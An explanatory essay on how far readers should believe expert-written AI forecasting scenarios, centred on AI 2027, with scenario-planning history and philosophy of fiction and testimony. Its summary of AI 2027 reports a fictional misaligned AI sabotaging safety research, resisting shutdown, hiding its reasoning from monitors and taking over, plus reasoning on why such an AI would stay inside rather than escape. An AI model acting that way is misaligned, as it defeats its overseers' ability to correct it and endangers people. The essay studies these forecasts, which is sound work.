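# Expert-Written AI Scenarios: Testimony, Fiction, and How Much to Believe Them

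## What a forecasting scenario is, and why its status is disputed

A forecasting scenario is a detailed account of one possible future, usually told as a sequence of dated events and meant to inform judgement about the real future. American defence analysts began writing such accounts in the 1950s, and large companies adopted the practice around 1970. In recent years, artificial intelligence researchers have published scenarios for a general audience. These often centre on invented companies and include a note that the story is one plausible path, not a prediction.

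*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely read example published that April, describes how AI might surpass human beings within a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the group's drafts. In the entry for February 2027, China's leadership orders its spies to steal Agent-2, the most capable model of an American company called OpenBrain. Early one morning a monitoring program detects an unusual data transfer, and the company's leaders alert the White House.

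It is unclear what a reader who trusts these authors should believe about the theft. Perhaps she should believe that Chinese agents will steal some leading American model at about that time, or only that such a theft is more likely than she had supposed. Or perhaps she should believe nothing new, as with a theft in a thriller. She should not believe that it will happen as written, since OpenBrain does not exist. The authors' comments support more than one of these readings. In a box beside the story, they write "we think" before the remark that Chinese intelligence would have compromised the company for years. In the next paragraph, they write "we imagine" before describing the theft itself, in which some 25 servers each leak about 4 percent of the model. Most sentences in the story have neither label.

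### The terms of the dispute

An assertion is a statement that commits the speaker to its truth. If a colleague says that the train leaves at nine and it leaves at eight, she was wrong, and anyone who missed it because of her can fairly complain. Testimony is telling people something that they may come to believe on the teller's word. It usually consists of assertions, though philosophers dispute whether it has to. A fictive statement is one that a writer offers for readers to imagine, without committing to its truth. For example, a novelist who invents a bank robbery in Zurich has not misinformed readers about the city.

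Speakers can also commit to their claims to different degrees. A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "I think" or "probably", that signals that the speaker does not claim to know that a particular sentence is true. A framing disclaimer, such as "this is a scenario, not a prediction", tells readers how to take a whole text. Readers can use hedges to weigh each claim separately, but a framing disclaimer does not help them tell the claims the authors would bet money on from those they made up for colour.

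Credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Deference means moving one's credence towards an expert's because it is the expert's. Suppose a reader has a credence of 0.05 that a leading American model will be stolen during 2027, then learns that a forecaster she respects has a credence of 0.4. If she defers fully, she moves to 0.4; if she defers partly, she might move to 0.2. But if she reads the forecaster's reasons and would have moved just as far had a stranger written them, she has learned from an argument and has not deferred. A scenario usually combines arguments with its authors' authority, so it can be hard to tell which has changed a reader's credence.

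Dates need care as well. Suppose a forecaster is estimating when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive. She gives 2027 a probability of 20 percent, 2028 15 percent, 2029 10 percent and 2030 8 percent, and spreads the other 47 percent thinly over later years. Her modal year, the year she considers most likely, is 2027, even though she puts the odds at four to one against AGI arriving that year. Her median year, by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, is 2030, because that is when the running total first passes 50 percent (20 + 15 + 10 + 8 = 53).

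*AI 2027* is a similar case. In a note added to its website in November 2025, the authors explain that 2027 was their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median had already slipped from 2027 to 2028 when Alexander announced the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. So the title can honestly report the year the authors thought most likely, even though they thought the event would probably not happen by the end of that year.

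### Five kinds of statement about the future

Sentences about the same theft can serve quite different purposes. The examples below are invented, except the last, which paraphrases the story.

| Kind of statement | Example | What would show it to be mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Chinese agents will steal a leading American AI model in 2027. | The year ends without a theft. |
| Conditional forecast | If an American company automates its AI research, Chinese agents will steal its best model within a year. | A company automates its research and no theft follows within the year. |
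| Claim of possibility | Chinese agents could steal a leading American model in 2027. | Evidence that they lacked the means. A quiet year shows very little. |
| Recommendation | American companies should secure their models against foreign states before 2027. | Reasons to think that the cost exceeds the benefit. |
| Story | Early one morning, a monitoring program notices an unusual transfer of data. | Nothing that happens outside the story. |

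A prediction may also come with a probability, and then no single outcome refutes it. If someone gave the theft a 30 percent chance and it doesn't happen, that doesn't make her forecast wrong. Only a record of many such forecasts can show whether her probabilities are accurate.

*AI 2027* is written in the present tense throughout its story, so a reader can't tell from the grammar whether the authors believe a sentence or invented it. Its entries also depend on one another. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe working forward from the present by repeatedly asking "what would happen next", so it is natural to read the theft as a conditional forecast of what comes next, given everything the story has described up to January 2027. A reader who rejects the events of 2026 could accept that forecast and still not expect the theft to happen.

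Professional scenario planners usually place their work in the third row of the table. *Scenarios Overview*, a short guide to the method, defines scenarios as sets of two to four hypothetical futures that describe what could happen, not what will or should happen. The restriction is old, but the planners who made it famous did not fully follow it.

### From nuclear war to oil to AI

Herman Kahn developed the form in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. He studied thermonuclear war, which nobody had experienced, so he had little history from which to extrapolate. *The Future of Scenarios* (Galison 2014) recounts that Kahn defined a scenario in 1962 as the result of trying to describe "some hypothetical sequence of events" in more or less detail. Kahn thought one advantage of a story was that it forces the analyst to deal with particulars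 and interactions that an abstract treatment leaves out. In one of his examples, a general assures the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that a surprise attack will probably succeed, but Khrushchev worries that the officer at the other end of the telephone will pretend not to hear the order to fire. The dialogue is invented, but it illustrates how an attack that works on paper may fail because people have to carry it out. Galison calls such episodes "quasi-fictional" and places them between a story outline and a war game.

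*Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) reports that Kahn insisted these scenarios were hypothetical and saw no use for probabilities in them. But Kahn also made forecasts. *The Year 2000*, which he published with Anthony Wiener in 1967, lists one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) checks some of the book's forecasts. The status of scenarios has been disputed almost since the form began. Other futurists objected to Kahn's "surprise-free" scenario, a projection of existing trends, because readers would take it for a prediction and act on it.

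Pierre Wack, an economist at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, adapted Kahn's method to business. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, argues that forecasts, which assume that tomorrow will resemble today, are dangerous because they are so often right and then fail when a company most needs them. Shell's first scenarios only combined obvious uncertainties, and managers did not know what to do with them. In September 1972 the planners instead presented two families of futures. In one, the oil supply was disrupted around 1975. In the other, there was enough oil, and the planners spelled out what that would take. One version needed what they called three miracles: huge discoveries in every oil region at once, producing countries happy to run down their reserves, and no war or accident to interrupt supply. The planners included it to show managers how much they took for granted in their ordinary expectations.

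Even so, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios. Wack concluded that the team had been wrong to aim for documents that would hold up against later events, and the team set out instead to change how managers saw the world.

The Harvard Business Review (2013) describes scenario planning at Shell as something that "has never really been about predicting the future". Wack's own account supports only part of that. He writes that the planners considered the disruption the most likely outcome in 1972 and predetermined by 1973, in the way that heavy rain on the upper Ganges predetermines a flood downstream days later. They did not know when it would come or how far prices would rise, but "we knew it would happen", and they warned the managers in charge of exploration and production that those managers were about to lose most of their concessions. Wack was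 writing twelve years after the 1973 embargo, so some of the certainty may be hindsight. But if his account is roughly right, Shell's planners were asserting what they believed, without a date or a price, to managers whom they expected to act.

Many practitioners deliberately left out probabilities, and Millett reports several of their reasons. They argued that a probability turns one scenario into the official forecast, so managers stop preparing for the others, including unlikely ones with the most at stake. They also said that a probability suggests a precision nobody has, and that teams can often agree a story is plausible when they could never agree on its probability. General Electric's planners, however, attached intuitive probabilities to four scenarios of the American consumer market in the early 1970s, and the Battelle Memorial Institute built software that calculated the likelihood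 of whole scenarios from expert estimates. Millett is hardly neutral, having worked on more than a hundred projects, mostly with Battelle's method, but he makes a good point that people do not treat scenarios equally when probabilities are left out. They drift towards the ones they find interesting, which often reflect their own wishes, whereas anyone who states a probability has to explain the judgement behind it.

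Some writers on AI keep to the older practice. CFG, a European policy group, based its *Advanced AI Possible Futures* on nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents greatly speed up AI research. It took the 512 possible combinations of answers, discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and sorted the rest into about ten types. It described its scenarios as "not predictive".

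*AI 2027* differs from this in almost every respect. It follows one path, which forks late into two endings, and it returns to Kahn's dated sequence of events, which Wack had largely given up in favour of alternative end states. It gives probabilities and dates alongside the story and states that its goal is "predictive accuracy". It is also signed by its writers as forecasters, and the PDF edition says that the team has an "excellent track record". Companies were already relying on the "charismatic authority" of scenario practitioners by the mid-1980s, according to Fosbrook's *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (2017). A record of correct forecasts is a more specific credential. It gives readers a reason to believe claims about the future, so it matters only if *AI 2027* makes such claims.

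The word "scenario" covers all of these practices, which causes confusion. *Defining scenario* (2018) repeats a 1991 complaint that few techniques in the study of the future have caused "so much confusion", and finds that scholars still admit to this confusion.

### Two simple answers and three questions

One answer is that *AI 2027* is testimony. On this view, experts have said what they expect, the invented names are only a way of presenting it, and the experts were wrong if events turn out differently. Kokotajlo has talked this way. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times column, quotes him as saying "We predict" that AI will be better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so. In the same column, Ali Farhadi, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objects that the forecast does not seem to be grounded in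 scientific evidence. His objection makes sense only if *AI 2027* is a forecast, since novels aren't expected to be grounded in scientific evidence.

The other simple answer is that the scenario is only a story. The columnist also calls it "rigorously researched science fiction", and the authors are open about having invented OpenBrain. On this view, they are not claiming that a theft will occur in February 2027, and a reader who expects one has mistaken a story for a prediction.

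Neither answer fits the whole text. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, told Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the group tried to say what it thought most likely on the most important points, and then had to fill in many details it knew were unlikely. If every sentence were testimony, the authors would have testified to things they did not believe. But they also write on the website that concrete predictions make it possible "to evaluate years later who was right", which would be odd if the text were only a story.

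That leaves three questions. What, if anything, do the authors claim with a sentence such as the one about the theft? How far should a reader's credence move because these particular people wrote it? And who is responsible if it misleads someone? Answering one of these doesn't settle the others. A former spy's novel may assert nothing about real agencies and still be worth learning from, while a confident prediction may deserve no deference. Responsibility is harder to assign. If an AI company read the story, spent a fortune on guarding its models and went bankrupt, and nobody ever tried to steal them, the authors could reply that they had offered one possible future among many. The company could answer that they had also presented themselves as good forecasters.

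## What the authors of AI 2027 and similar scenarios say they are claiming

*AI 2027* explains its aims in its foreword, footnotes and side boxes, and its authors have said more in posts and interviews since. They do not always describe the work in the same way, and they are much more confident in some parts of the story than in others.

### The story and four of its sentences

*AI 2027* opens in mid-2025 with AI agents that bungle everyday tasks. OpenBrain, a fictional company, concentrates on AI that can help with AI research, and by early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50 percent faster than they would without that help. China, which is short of chips, begins merging its best researchers into one national project and steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 model in February 2027. In March OpenBrain has Agent-3, which codes better than any human, and runs 200,000 copies of it. By September it has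 Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher that is misaligned, meaning its goals are not the ones its makers intended. Staff find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their safety research, a whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the committee presses on. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves its own goals, AIs gradually take over the government and the economy, and in mid-2030 they kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, as Lifland summarised it to Filan in AXRP episode 50 (2026), the company switches to a safer way of building AI, the American AIs turn out to be aligned, and the United States and China make a deal.

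The authors stand behind some of their sentences more openly than others. These four cover most of the range.

| Short name | What the authors write | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Impact claim | "We predict" that superhuman AI's impact in the ten years to come "will be enormous, exceeding that of the Industrial Revolution". | First line of the foreword |
| Best-guess sentence | The scenario "represents our best guess about what that might look like". | Foreword on the website, with a footnote |
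| Theft | China's leaders tell "their spies and cyberforce to steal the weights" of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model. | Story, February 2027 |
| Benchmark forecast | "We forecast that mid-2025 agents will score 85% on SWEBench-Verified." | Note to the mid-2025 chapter of the PDF edition |

The authors make the impact claim in their own voice, as a prediction about the real world. It covers the ten years after April 2025 but gives no date for AGI. It also assumes that superhuman AI will exist within that time, which many critics would dispute.

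The best-guess sentence is about the scenario as a whole, and it claims more than most framing disclaimers do. In a footnote that partly qualifies this claim, *AI 2027* says that its authors "disagree somewhat amongst [themselves] about AI timelines", that their median date for AGI is somewhat later than the story's, and that "This scenario depicts something like our mode."

Unlike the theft, which is an event in the story, the benchmark forecast contains no invented names. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems from public software projects, and an AI system's score is the share it solves. In the PDF edition of *AI 2027*, the forecast is a note to a passage in which coding AIs work more like employees and sometimes save "hours or even days". The note turns that loose description into a number that anyone could check within months.

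In the panel beside its 2026 entries, *AI 2027* puts global capital spending on AI at $1 trillion and OpenBrain's revenue for the year at $35 billion. Anyone can compare the first figure with real spending. The revenue figure is harder to check because OpenBrain is fictional, so a reader must first decide which real company it stands for. Presumably it is whichever one is ahead, since the scenario puts OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind.

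### Best guess, most likely year or fast case

The website's foreword says that *AI 2027* depicts "one of many possible futures". This barely weakens the claim that the scenario is a "best guess", since even the most accurate detailed forecast ever made would be one of many possible futures. The foreword complains that claims about the future are often vague, and says that *AI 2027* tries to be as concrete and quantitative as possible, even though this means describing a single path.

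The PDF edition has a more modest foreword. It keeps the impact claim but omits "best guess" and the stated goal of predictive accuracy. The authors say instead that they rewrote the scenario until they had one they "thought was plausible", and that "much of this is guesswork". This is a weaker claim, because a scenario can have been plausible even if its events don't happen, whereas a best guess would have been wrong.

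In another footnote on its website, *AI 2027* says that people sometimes mix prediction and recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. It says its authors "emphatically are not doing this" and adds that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". The denial makes sense only if readers might otherwise suspect a forecast of being slanted, so it is some evidence that the authors thought they were forecasting rather than writing fiction. That hope also makes their record harder to judge. If American companies read about the theft, improve their security and are never robbed, the forecast will have failed partly because people believed it.

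Alexander was the most cautious author about speed. "Do we really think things will move this fast? Sort of no", he wrote in his launch post for Astral Codex Ten. He suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about an 80% chance that things go more slowly. He and other members of the team had median forecasts in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

A scenario can be both a forecaster's best guess and 80th percentile fast, as the earlier example shows. The forecaster thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but she gave it a probability of only 20 percent and put the other 80 percent on slower outcomes. People will probably give 2027 more credence if they hear it described as the "most likely year" and less if they hear "80th percentile fast".

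*AI 2027* starts its intelligence explosion in the year the authors thought most likely, but bases the explosion's pace on their median estimate. During 2027 the story's AIs go from mostly doing the job of a research engineer to surpassing all humans at all tasks. In a side box, *AI 2027* calls this pace "roughly our median guess" and says it could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster, a range of about ten weeks to five years. However, Alexander reports in his post that the other members of the team expected automation to progress more slowly.

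Lifland summarized the group's aim to AXRP as a story "as plausible as possible" for the amount of detail it contained. He admitted that they never worked out precisely what this meant, but he explained why it could not mean choosing the most likely event at every point. If there is a 3 percent chance each month of something extraordinary, the most likely outcome in any given month is that nothing extraordinary happens, so a story built from the most likely steps will never contain such an event. Over two years, however, the chance of at least one is about 52 percent (1 − 0.97²⁴), so the story would be calmer than its authors expect the world to be. Lifland thinks they probably should have included more strange events, although each one would have given critics something specific to mock.

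*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published soon after the scenario, raises a related worry about dates. Its author says that nobody associated with the project seems to expect things to go as fast as depicted, and attributes the speed to the method of repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step. People who plan a building project that way usually finish late, because they picture each stage going normally and leave out the delays they can't foresee. The version posted on the forum LessWrong named Nikola Jurkovic, who helped write the timelines forecast, as a possible exception who might expect the depicted speed. A reply there gave a median date for AGI in the second half of 2028.

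Lifland and the MIRI commentary disagree about what the method leaves out, but they agree that a story can be unlikely even if each step in it is likely. This limits what "best guess" can mean for a story this long. The authors could reasonably think their story was at least as probable as any rival of equal detail and still think it very improbable.

They have been less guarded about their successes. In *Introducing Plan A*, his July 2026 post about the group's next big scenario, Alexander writes that *AI 2027* "predicted the rise and quick takeover of coding agents in early 2026". The website's foreword also credits Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario with predicting chip export controls and $100 million training runs. If the parts of a scenario that came true count as predictions, the misses do too. To his credit, Alexander listed several of the 2021 scenario's misses when he launched *AI 2027*,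 including a wave of AI propaganda that never came.

### Why the year stayed at 2027

The year in the title predates the published text. Lifland told AXRP that he wrote the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo, whose median forecast for AGI was then 2027. Lifland remembers Kokotajlo reasoning that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps. Kokotajlo thought companies mainly had to train AI to do those, which did not seem likely to take decades.

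The group built its story around AGI arriving in 2027, and kept that date when Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028 before publication. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year and that "it would be annoying to change". Lifland says that moving AGI to 2028 or 2029, or making the later stages twice as fast or slow, would have affected everything else in the story and taken a great deal of work. Kokotajlo has added that a one-year delay would hardly have changed the story's implications, and that the team would have rewritten it if 2027 had stopped looking plausible.

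The website publishes the story with research supplements, including a quantitative model of when AI will automate coding. The story's date came from Kokotajlo's earlier judgement, not from that model. According to Lifland, only some of the supplements supplied material for the story. The group finished most of its forecast of computing power early and put the numbers straight into the story. For the AIs' goals, the group listed hypotheses and used the one it found most likely. It made the timelines forecast later, mainly as "an explanation of our reasoning", and that modelling gave the team no reason to abandon the date. This is still a reason to take 2027 seriously, but a weaker one than if a model had arrived at the year independently.

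OpenBrain's large lead over its competitors has a similar history. Lifland recalls that OpenAI seemed to be ahead in early 2024, and the group assumed by default that one company would stay in front. As publication approached, they began to think several companies might be close together, but they kept the single leader for the same reason they kept the date. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely and that they could probably have foreseen it. So at least two of the main features of *AI 2027* reflected the authors' views from a year before publication better than their views when it came out.

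*AI 2027* added a note to its foreword in November 2025 "to prevent misunderstandings". The note begins "we don't know exactly when AGI will be built" and then calls 2027 "our modal (most likely) year at the time of publication". The footnote to the best-guess sentence had said almost all of this from the start, but many readers never open footnotes. Lifland told AXRP that the title had helped to fix attention on the date more than the group had anticipated, and that some people were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the median.

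### Which parts the authors would defend

*AI 2027* claims less confidence in its later predictions than in its earlier ones. A box at the end of 2026 describes the forecast up to that point as "substantially more grounded than what follows". For 2025 and 2026, the forecast mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, the story's AIs speed up AI research, and the trends stop being a good guide. By October 2027, the forecast relies on guesses about the strategies of AIs more capable than the best humans in most domains. *AI 2027* compares this to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

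AI Futures Project's *About Us* page places the end of the scenario's firmer part in April 2027. The group runs a four-hour role-playing exercise in which 8 to 14 people act out the arrival of AGI. It starts the exercise at that point in the story because it is the last period that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". By then in the story, an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The group bases the theft on its view that security at real AGI companies is unlikely to become good enough to stop China in the near future.

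AI 2027 includes China's theft of a leading American model in the part of the story its authors trust most, and they state the belief behind it outright. They don't vouch in the same way for the month, the number of servers or the early-morning alert. Their claim seems to be roughly that if AI progresses as fast as in the story, China will probably have stolen such a model by the spring of 2027. A reader who trusted the authors could learn this conditional forecast from the story, but she would have to know about the page describing the role-playing game to be sure she wasn't reading too much into a plot twist.

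The group also put money behind its forecasts. It offered $100 to anyone who found an error, and at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind about a forecast important enough that it would have written a substantially different scenario. It invited people to bet against forecasts they disagreed with. It also offered $2,500 for a good alternative scenario, judged on quality because nobody could yet know which scenario would prove accurate.

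*AI 2027* sometimes explains what would follow if one of its details turned out to be wrong. In the scenario, OpenBrain's earlier models wrote out their reasoning in English, but in March 2027 its AI begins to reason in "neuralese", long strings of numbers that people can't read. In a box, *AI 2027* forecasts that this technique will look much more worthwhile by April 2027. If it doesn't, *AI 2027* says, something else might serve the same purpose in the story, such as models learning to hide messages in innocent-looking English. But if the AIs that automate research still reason in mostly honest English, people will notice misaligned goals much more easily, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

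The authors have arguments for other parts of the plot. In AI 2027, the misaligned Agent-4 stays inside the company that built it, though many people imagine such an AI would try to escape, and it sabotages research so that the next model will serve Agent-4's goals. Lifland defended this choice at length on AXRP and credited Kokotajlo with it. He argued that an escaped AI would find few powerful chips it could use unnoticed and would soon fall behind the AIs still inside the companies, while one that stayed could end up advising the company's leaders and then the government's. He did allow that escape might make sense for an AI that could not shape its successor. This part of the story depicts something its authors believe and can give reasons for, and readers can weigh those reasons whether or not they trust the authors.

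The AI 2027 team is much less confident about what Agent-4 wants. AI 2027 summarises its goals as continuing AI research, gaining knowledge and influence, and avoiding being shut down. Almost any agent would find these useful as means to something else, but Agent-4 has come to want them for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving this outcome a probability of "maybe 10% or 20%", though he had forgotten the exact figure. The team considered it the most likely of many hypotheses, each unlikely on its own. In a box, they tell readers that they are very uncertain and are describing one specific hypothesis "in the spirit of concreteness required by this project". They also had no method for predicting whether AI would be misaligned at all. Lifland said misalignment was the team's median view when it started work, and described himself as "generally confused" about the chance of avoiding it.

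Most of the authors also did not confidently expect the human extinction that the race ending is best known for. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50 percent, and said that many of the authors were close to 50 percent when they wrote the scenario. He reasons that AIs in full control could keep people alive using very few of their resources, and might do so if they cared about them even slightly. He does defend the scenario's claim that humans lose control. In his view, the point of no return comes in late 2027, when misaligned AIs are in control, and the killing in 2030 is one of several things they might do with their power. He doesn't think the group gave much thought to why the AIs wait more than two years.

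None of this is apparent from the 2030 entry, where the AI releases its weapons and robots scan the victims' brains for "future study or revival". *AI 2027* adds a footnote: "Arguably this means only a few people actually died. Arguably." The footnote is a joke about whether a copied mind survives, not an estimate of how likely human extinction is.

### Why there are two endings

AI 2027 has two incompatible endings, which is unusual for a forecast. When Filan asked why on AXRP, Lifland said the group wanted to know what success would look like and which decisions would separate it from failure. He said they also worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were, and hoped that two would appeal to more readers.

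*AI 2027* explains that its race ending was written first, following what seemed most plausible. Its authors then asked what would most likely lead to people staying in control instead, starting from the same point. The slowdown ending is therefore a conditional forecast, and they did not expect its condition to hold. Including both endings does not show that they considered them equally likely. Lifland agreed with Filan that humanity gets luckier in the slowdown ending than it should. In that ending, the company has only a few months to spare and can't be confident that its safety work has succeeded.

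The group had wanted a happy ending in which making AI safe took a pause longer than two or three months, and the world managed it. Lifland said they tried for some time but could not write a version whose international politics seemed realistic to them. Neither ending shows that they found it hard to imagine the United States and China stopping for long enough.

AI 2027 also warns readers against treating its happier ending as advice. In a box headed "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation", its authors write that they "do not endorse many of the choices made in either branch", although they think slowing down is better than racing. They promised recommendations in later work.

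### A recommendation told in the same way

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is another long scenario with dated events, but it calls itself "a recommendation, not a prediction". Its authors write that it describes what they think should happen and that they consider it "plausible enough to aim for". In the scenario, the governments of the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, from 2030 to 2040.

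Even the short announcement contains a forecast, since 2030 is the date the authors expect in their story if nobody follows the plan. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* shows more clearly how the scenario mixes forecast with assumption. He contributed some of the writing but is not listed as an author, and he stresses that the opinions in his post are his own. He says America in the scenario is "wise and foresightful by narrative fiat", while its rivals "have to behave in believable ways". The authors decided what American leaders would do, then tried to predict how China would respond. They think it plausible that China would agree to a deal, partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.

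The recommendation depends on these predictions. Under the plan, each country inspects the other's data centres, and the authors estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. They calculate that a government that hid the remaining 1.5 percent and trained a military AI on them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If it needed only three years, the plan could fail even if American leaders did everything the authors ask of them. Calling the scenario a recommendation means that readers shouldn't expect its events to happen, but the authors still need to be right about how many chips a government could hide.

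One reader, replying to the announcement, praises the level of detail but doubts that by 2028 political leaders will have come to see AI as AI safety researchers do. The reader also asks why the American government in the story never takes over the AI companies, when it would have strong political motives to do so. Both are objections to forecasts, and calling the document a plan does not answer them.

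In the story, aligned AIs receive control over the most dangerous powers of government around 2040, and an intelligence explosion follows soon afterwards. Alexander says the timing of the explosion is "just for narrative flow", and that if the AIs needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should give them until 2100. So the year in this title, which is when superintelligence arrives in the story, needs interpreting too.

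People seem to have found the new label easier to repeat. Kevin Frazier, who hosts a podcast from Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, introduced Kokotajlo by calling *AI 2040* a "policy roadmap" that details its authors' recommendations. That is close to the authors' own description. With *AI 2027*, they had to add a note explaining what they had meant.

### Works closer to fiction

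Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI rely less on a story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue in ordinary prose that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and the middle part of the book tells how an AI called Sable might do it, as one example. They are sure of that outcome but don't claim to know how it would come about. Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* team, by contrast, trusted its account of events up to the spring of 2027 but was divided about whether everyone would die in the end.

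Yudkowsky had warned against this kind of writing in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, which criticised people who bring up films such as *The Terminator* in discussions of real AI. He pointed out that a storyteller has to choose one version of every detail instead of giving probabilities, so even a careful author's story is not an analysis. He also thought that a film could shape people's expectations even when they knew it was fiction. The story of Sable is consistent with the first point, because the book's argument does not rest on it. The second problem is harder to avoid, since a vivid story may influence readers whatever its authors meant it to prove.

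Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on nuclear weapons, went further towards fiction in *The 2020 Commission Report on the North Korean Nuclear Attacks Against the United States* (2018). The book takes the form of an official inquiry into a nuclear war in March 2020, which begins after North Korea shoots down a South Korean airliner by mistake. It features real leaders and was set less than two years ahead. Its invented commissioners describe the war with the certainty of hindsight, where a forecaster would have to write "probably". But the cover calls the book "a speculative novel", so readers knew that Lewis did not share the commissioners' certainty. He was warning that a war could start in a similar way, so no forecast of his failed when March 2020 passed without one.

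## Whether statements inside a fiction can be testimony

The Elizabethan poet Philip Sidney gave the classic defence of storytellers against the charge of lying. He wrote in his essay on poetry that the poet "nothing affirms, and therefore never lies" (Poetry Foundation, modern spelling). For Sidney, lying means affirming something false, and a poet doesn't ask anyone to believe the story. Some critics thought that naming characters implied they were real. Sidney replied that lawyers argue hypothetical cases about "John of the Stile" and "John of the Nokes", and nobody calls them liars. OpenBrain looks much like one of these placeholder names.

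But Sidney adds that the poet "cites not authorities of other histories" and calls on the Muses instead. *AI 2027* cites many authorities in footnotes, boxes and research supplements, and it affirms some things outright, such as the impact claim. Sidney meant his defence for pure invention, and philosophers disagree about what happens when a writer mixes invention with fact.

### What storytellers do instead of asserting

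*The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (Searle, 1975) compares a New York Times report with the opening of an Iris Murdoch novel, in which a young officer potters in a Dublin garden in April 1916. The reporter takes on four obligations by making an assertion. She commits herself to the truth of what she writes, and she must believe it and be able to give evidence for it. It also must not already be obvious to both her and her readers. Murdoch takes on none of these obligations, so she has made no mistake if no such officer was gardening in Dublin then.

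Searle concludes that Murdoch is pretending to make assertions, without trying to fool anyone, as someone might pretend to be Nixon in a game of charades. Her words keep their ordinary meanings, but a convention shared by writers and readers suspends the usual obligations of assertion. Searle argues that, as a result, only the author's intentions can identify a text as fiction, not its wording. This fits *AI 2027*, which uses the present tense throughout.

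Novels also contain sentences that seem to be about the real world, and there are three main views of these. Searle and Gregory Currie think a novel can be a patchwork of fictive statements and plain assertions. *Assertions in Literary Fiction* (Mikkonen, 2009) repeats Currie's example of Walter Scott, who interrupts the story of *Guy Mannering* to tell readers about the condition of Scottish gypsies. Martinich (2017) objects that writers blend fact and invention too thoroughly for this, and doubts that they keep switching between pretending and not pretending. Kathleen Stock holds that every statement in a novel is fictive but some are also assertions, so Scott could continue his fiction and inform his readers in the same sentence, without switching.

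James Mahon, Neri Marsili and Andreas Stokke hold that fictions contain no assertions. Stokke (2023), in *Fictional force*, discusses A. S. Byatt's novel *The Children's Book*, where she writes that the Fabian Society branched out of the Fellowship of the New Life in 1884. This is true, and Byatt probably wanted readers to believe it. A historian who got the year wrong when it was easy to look up would be careless, but Stokke thinks nobody could fairly accuse a novelist of carelessness for the same mistake. In his view, Byatt is only adding to what is true according to her novel, even if she hopes readers will also learn some history. Marsili (2023), in *Fictions that Purport to Tell the Truth*, argues that fictions can still indirectly communicate that part of what they recount is true.

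But people do complain about errors in fiction. Salman Rushdie criticised the film *Slumdog Millionaire* for piling up impossibilities. García-Carpintero (2016), in *Recent Debates on Learning from Fiction*, finds this criticism understandable because the film aims for realism. Stokke thinks such complaints about a novel like *The Da Vinci Code* are misguided, though he accepts that a novelist can set out to mislead.

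Some philosophers test whether a statement is an assertion by asking whether the writer could disown it without contradicting herself. Byatt could say that she had moved a date to suit her plot. *AI 2027* could disown the statement that spies rob a company called OpenBrain. But it could hardly say "We predict" that the impact of superhuman AI will be enormous and then disown that too.

### Two definitions of testimony

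Most philosophers think that people testify only to what they assert. Jennifer Lackey's definition is broader. It covers any act of communication that conveys information partly through its content, if the speaker reasonably intends to convey that information or others can reasonably take her to be conveying it. Under this definition, if someone asks what you thought of a colleague's book and you reply "I like the cover", you have testified that you didn't like the book. But a telephone salesperson with an Australian accent has not testified to being Australian, because you learned it from the sound of the words, not their content.

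*Fiction as a defeater* (Stokke, 2025) combines these two definitions with the three views of fiction to show when a work of fiction can contain testimony.

| View of fiction | If testimony must be asserted | On Lackey's broader definition |
|---|---|---|
| A patchwork of assertions and fictive statements | Yes | Yes |
| Fictive statements, some of which are also assertions | Yes | Yes |
| No assertions | No | Yes |

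Only one of the six combinations rules out testimony. But the table covers whole works, and a novel that contains some testimony will also contain many sentences that are not testimony on any view.

Of the four sample sentences from *AI 2027*, the impact claim and the best-guess sentence are the easiest to classify. Both come from the foreword, where the authors speak for themselves. Mikkonen warns that a novelist may still be playing a literary role in a preface, but nothing suggests that here, so both sentences are testimony on either definition. The impact claim is testimony about the world, while the best-guess sentence is testimony about what the authors think of their own story. A reader who takes their word for the best-guess sentence learns roughly that they thought no equally detailed story was likelier, but does not learn that the story's events will happen.

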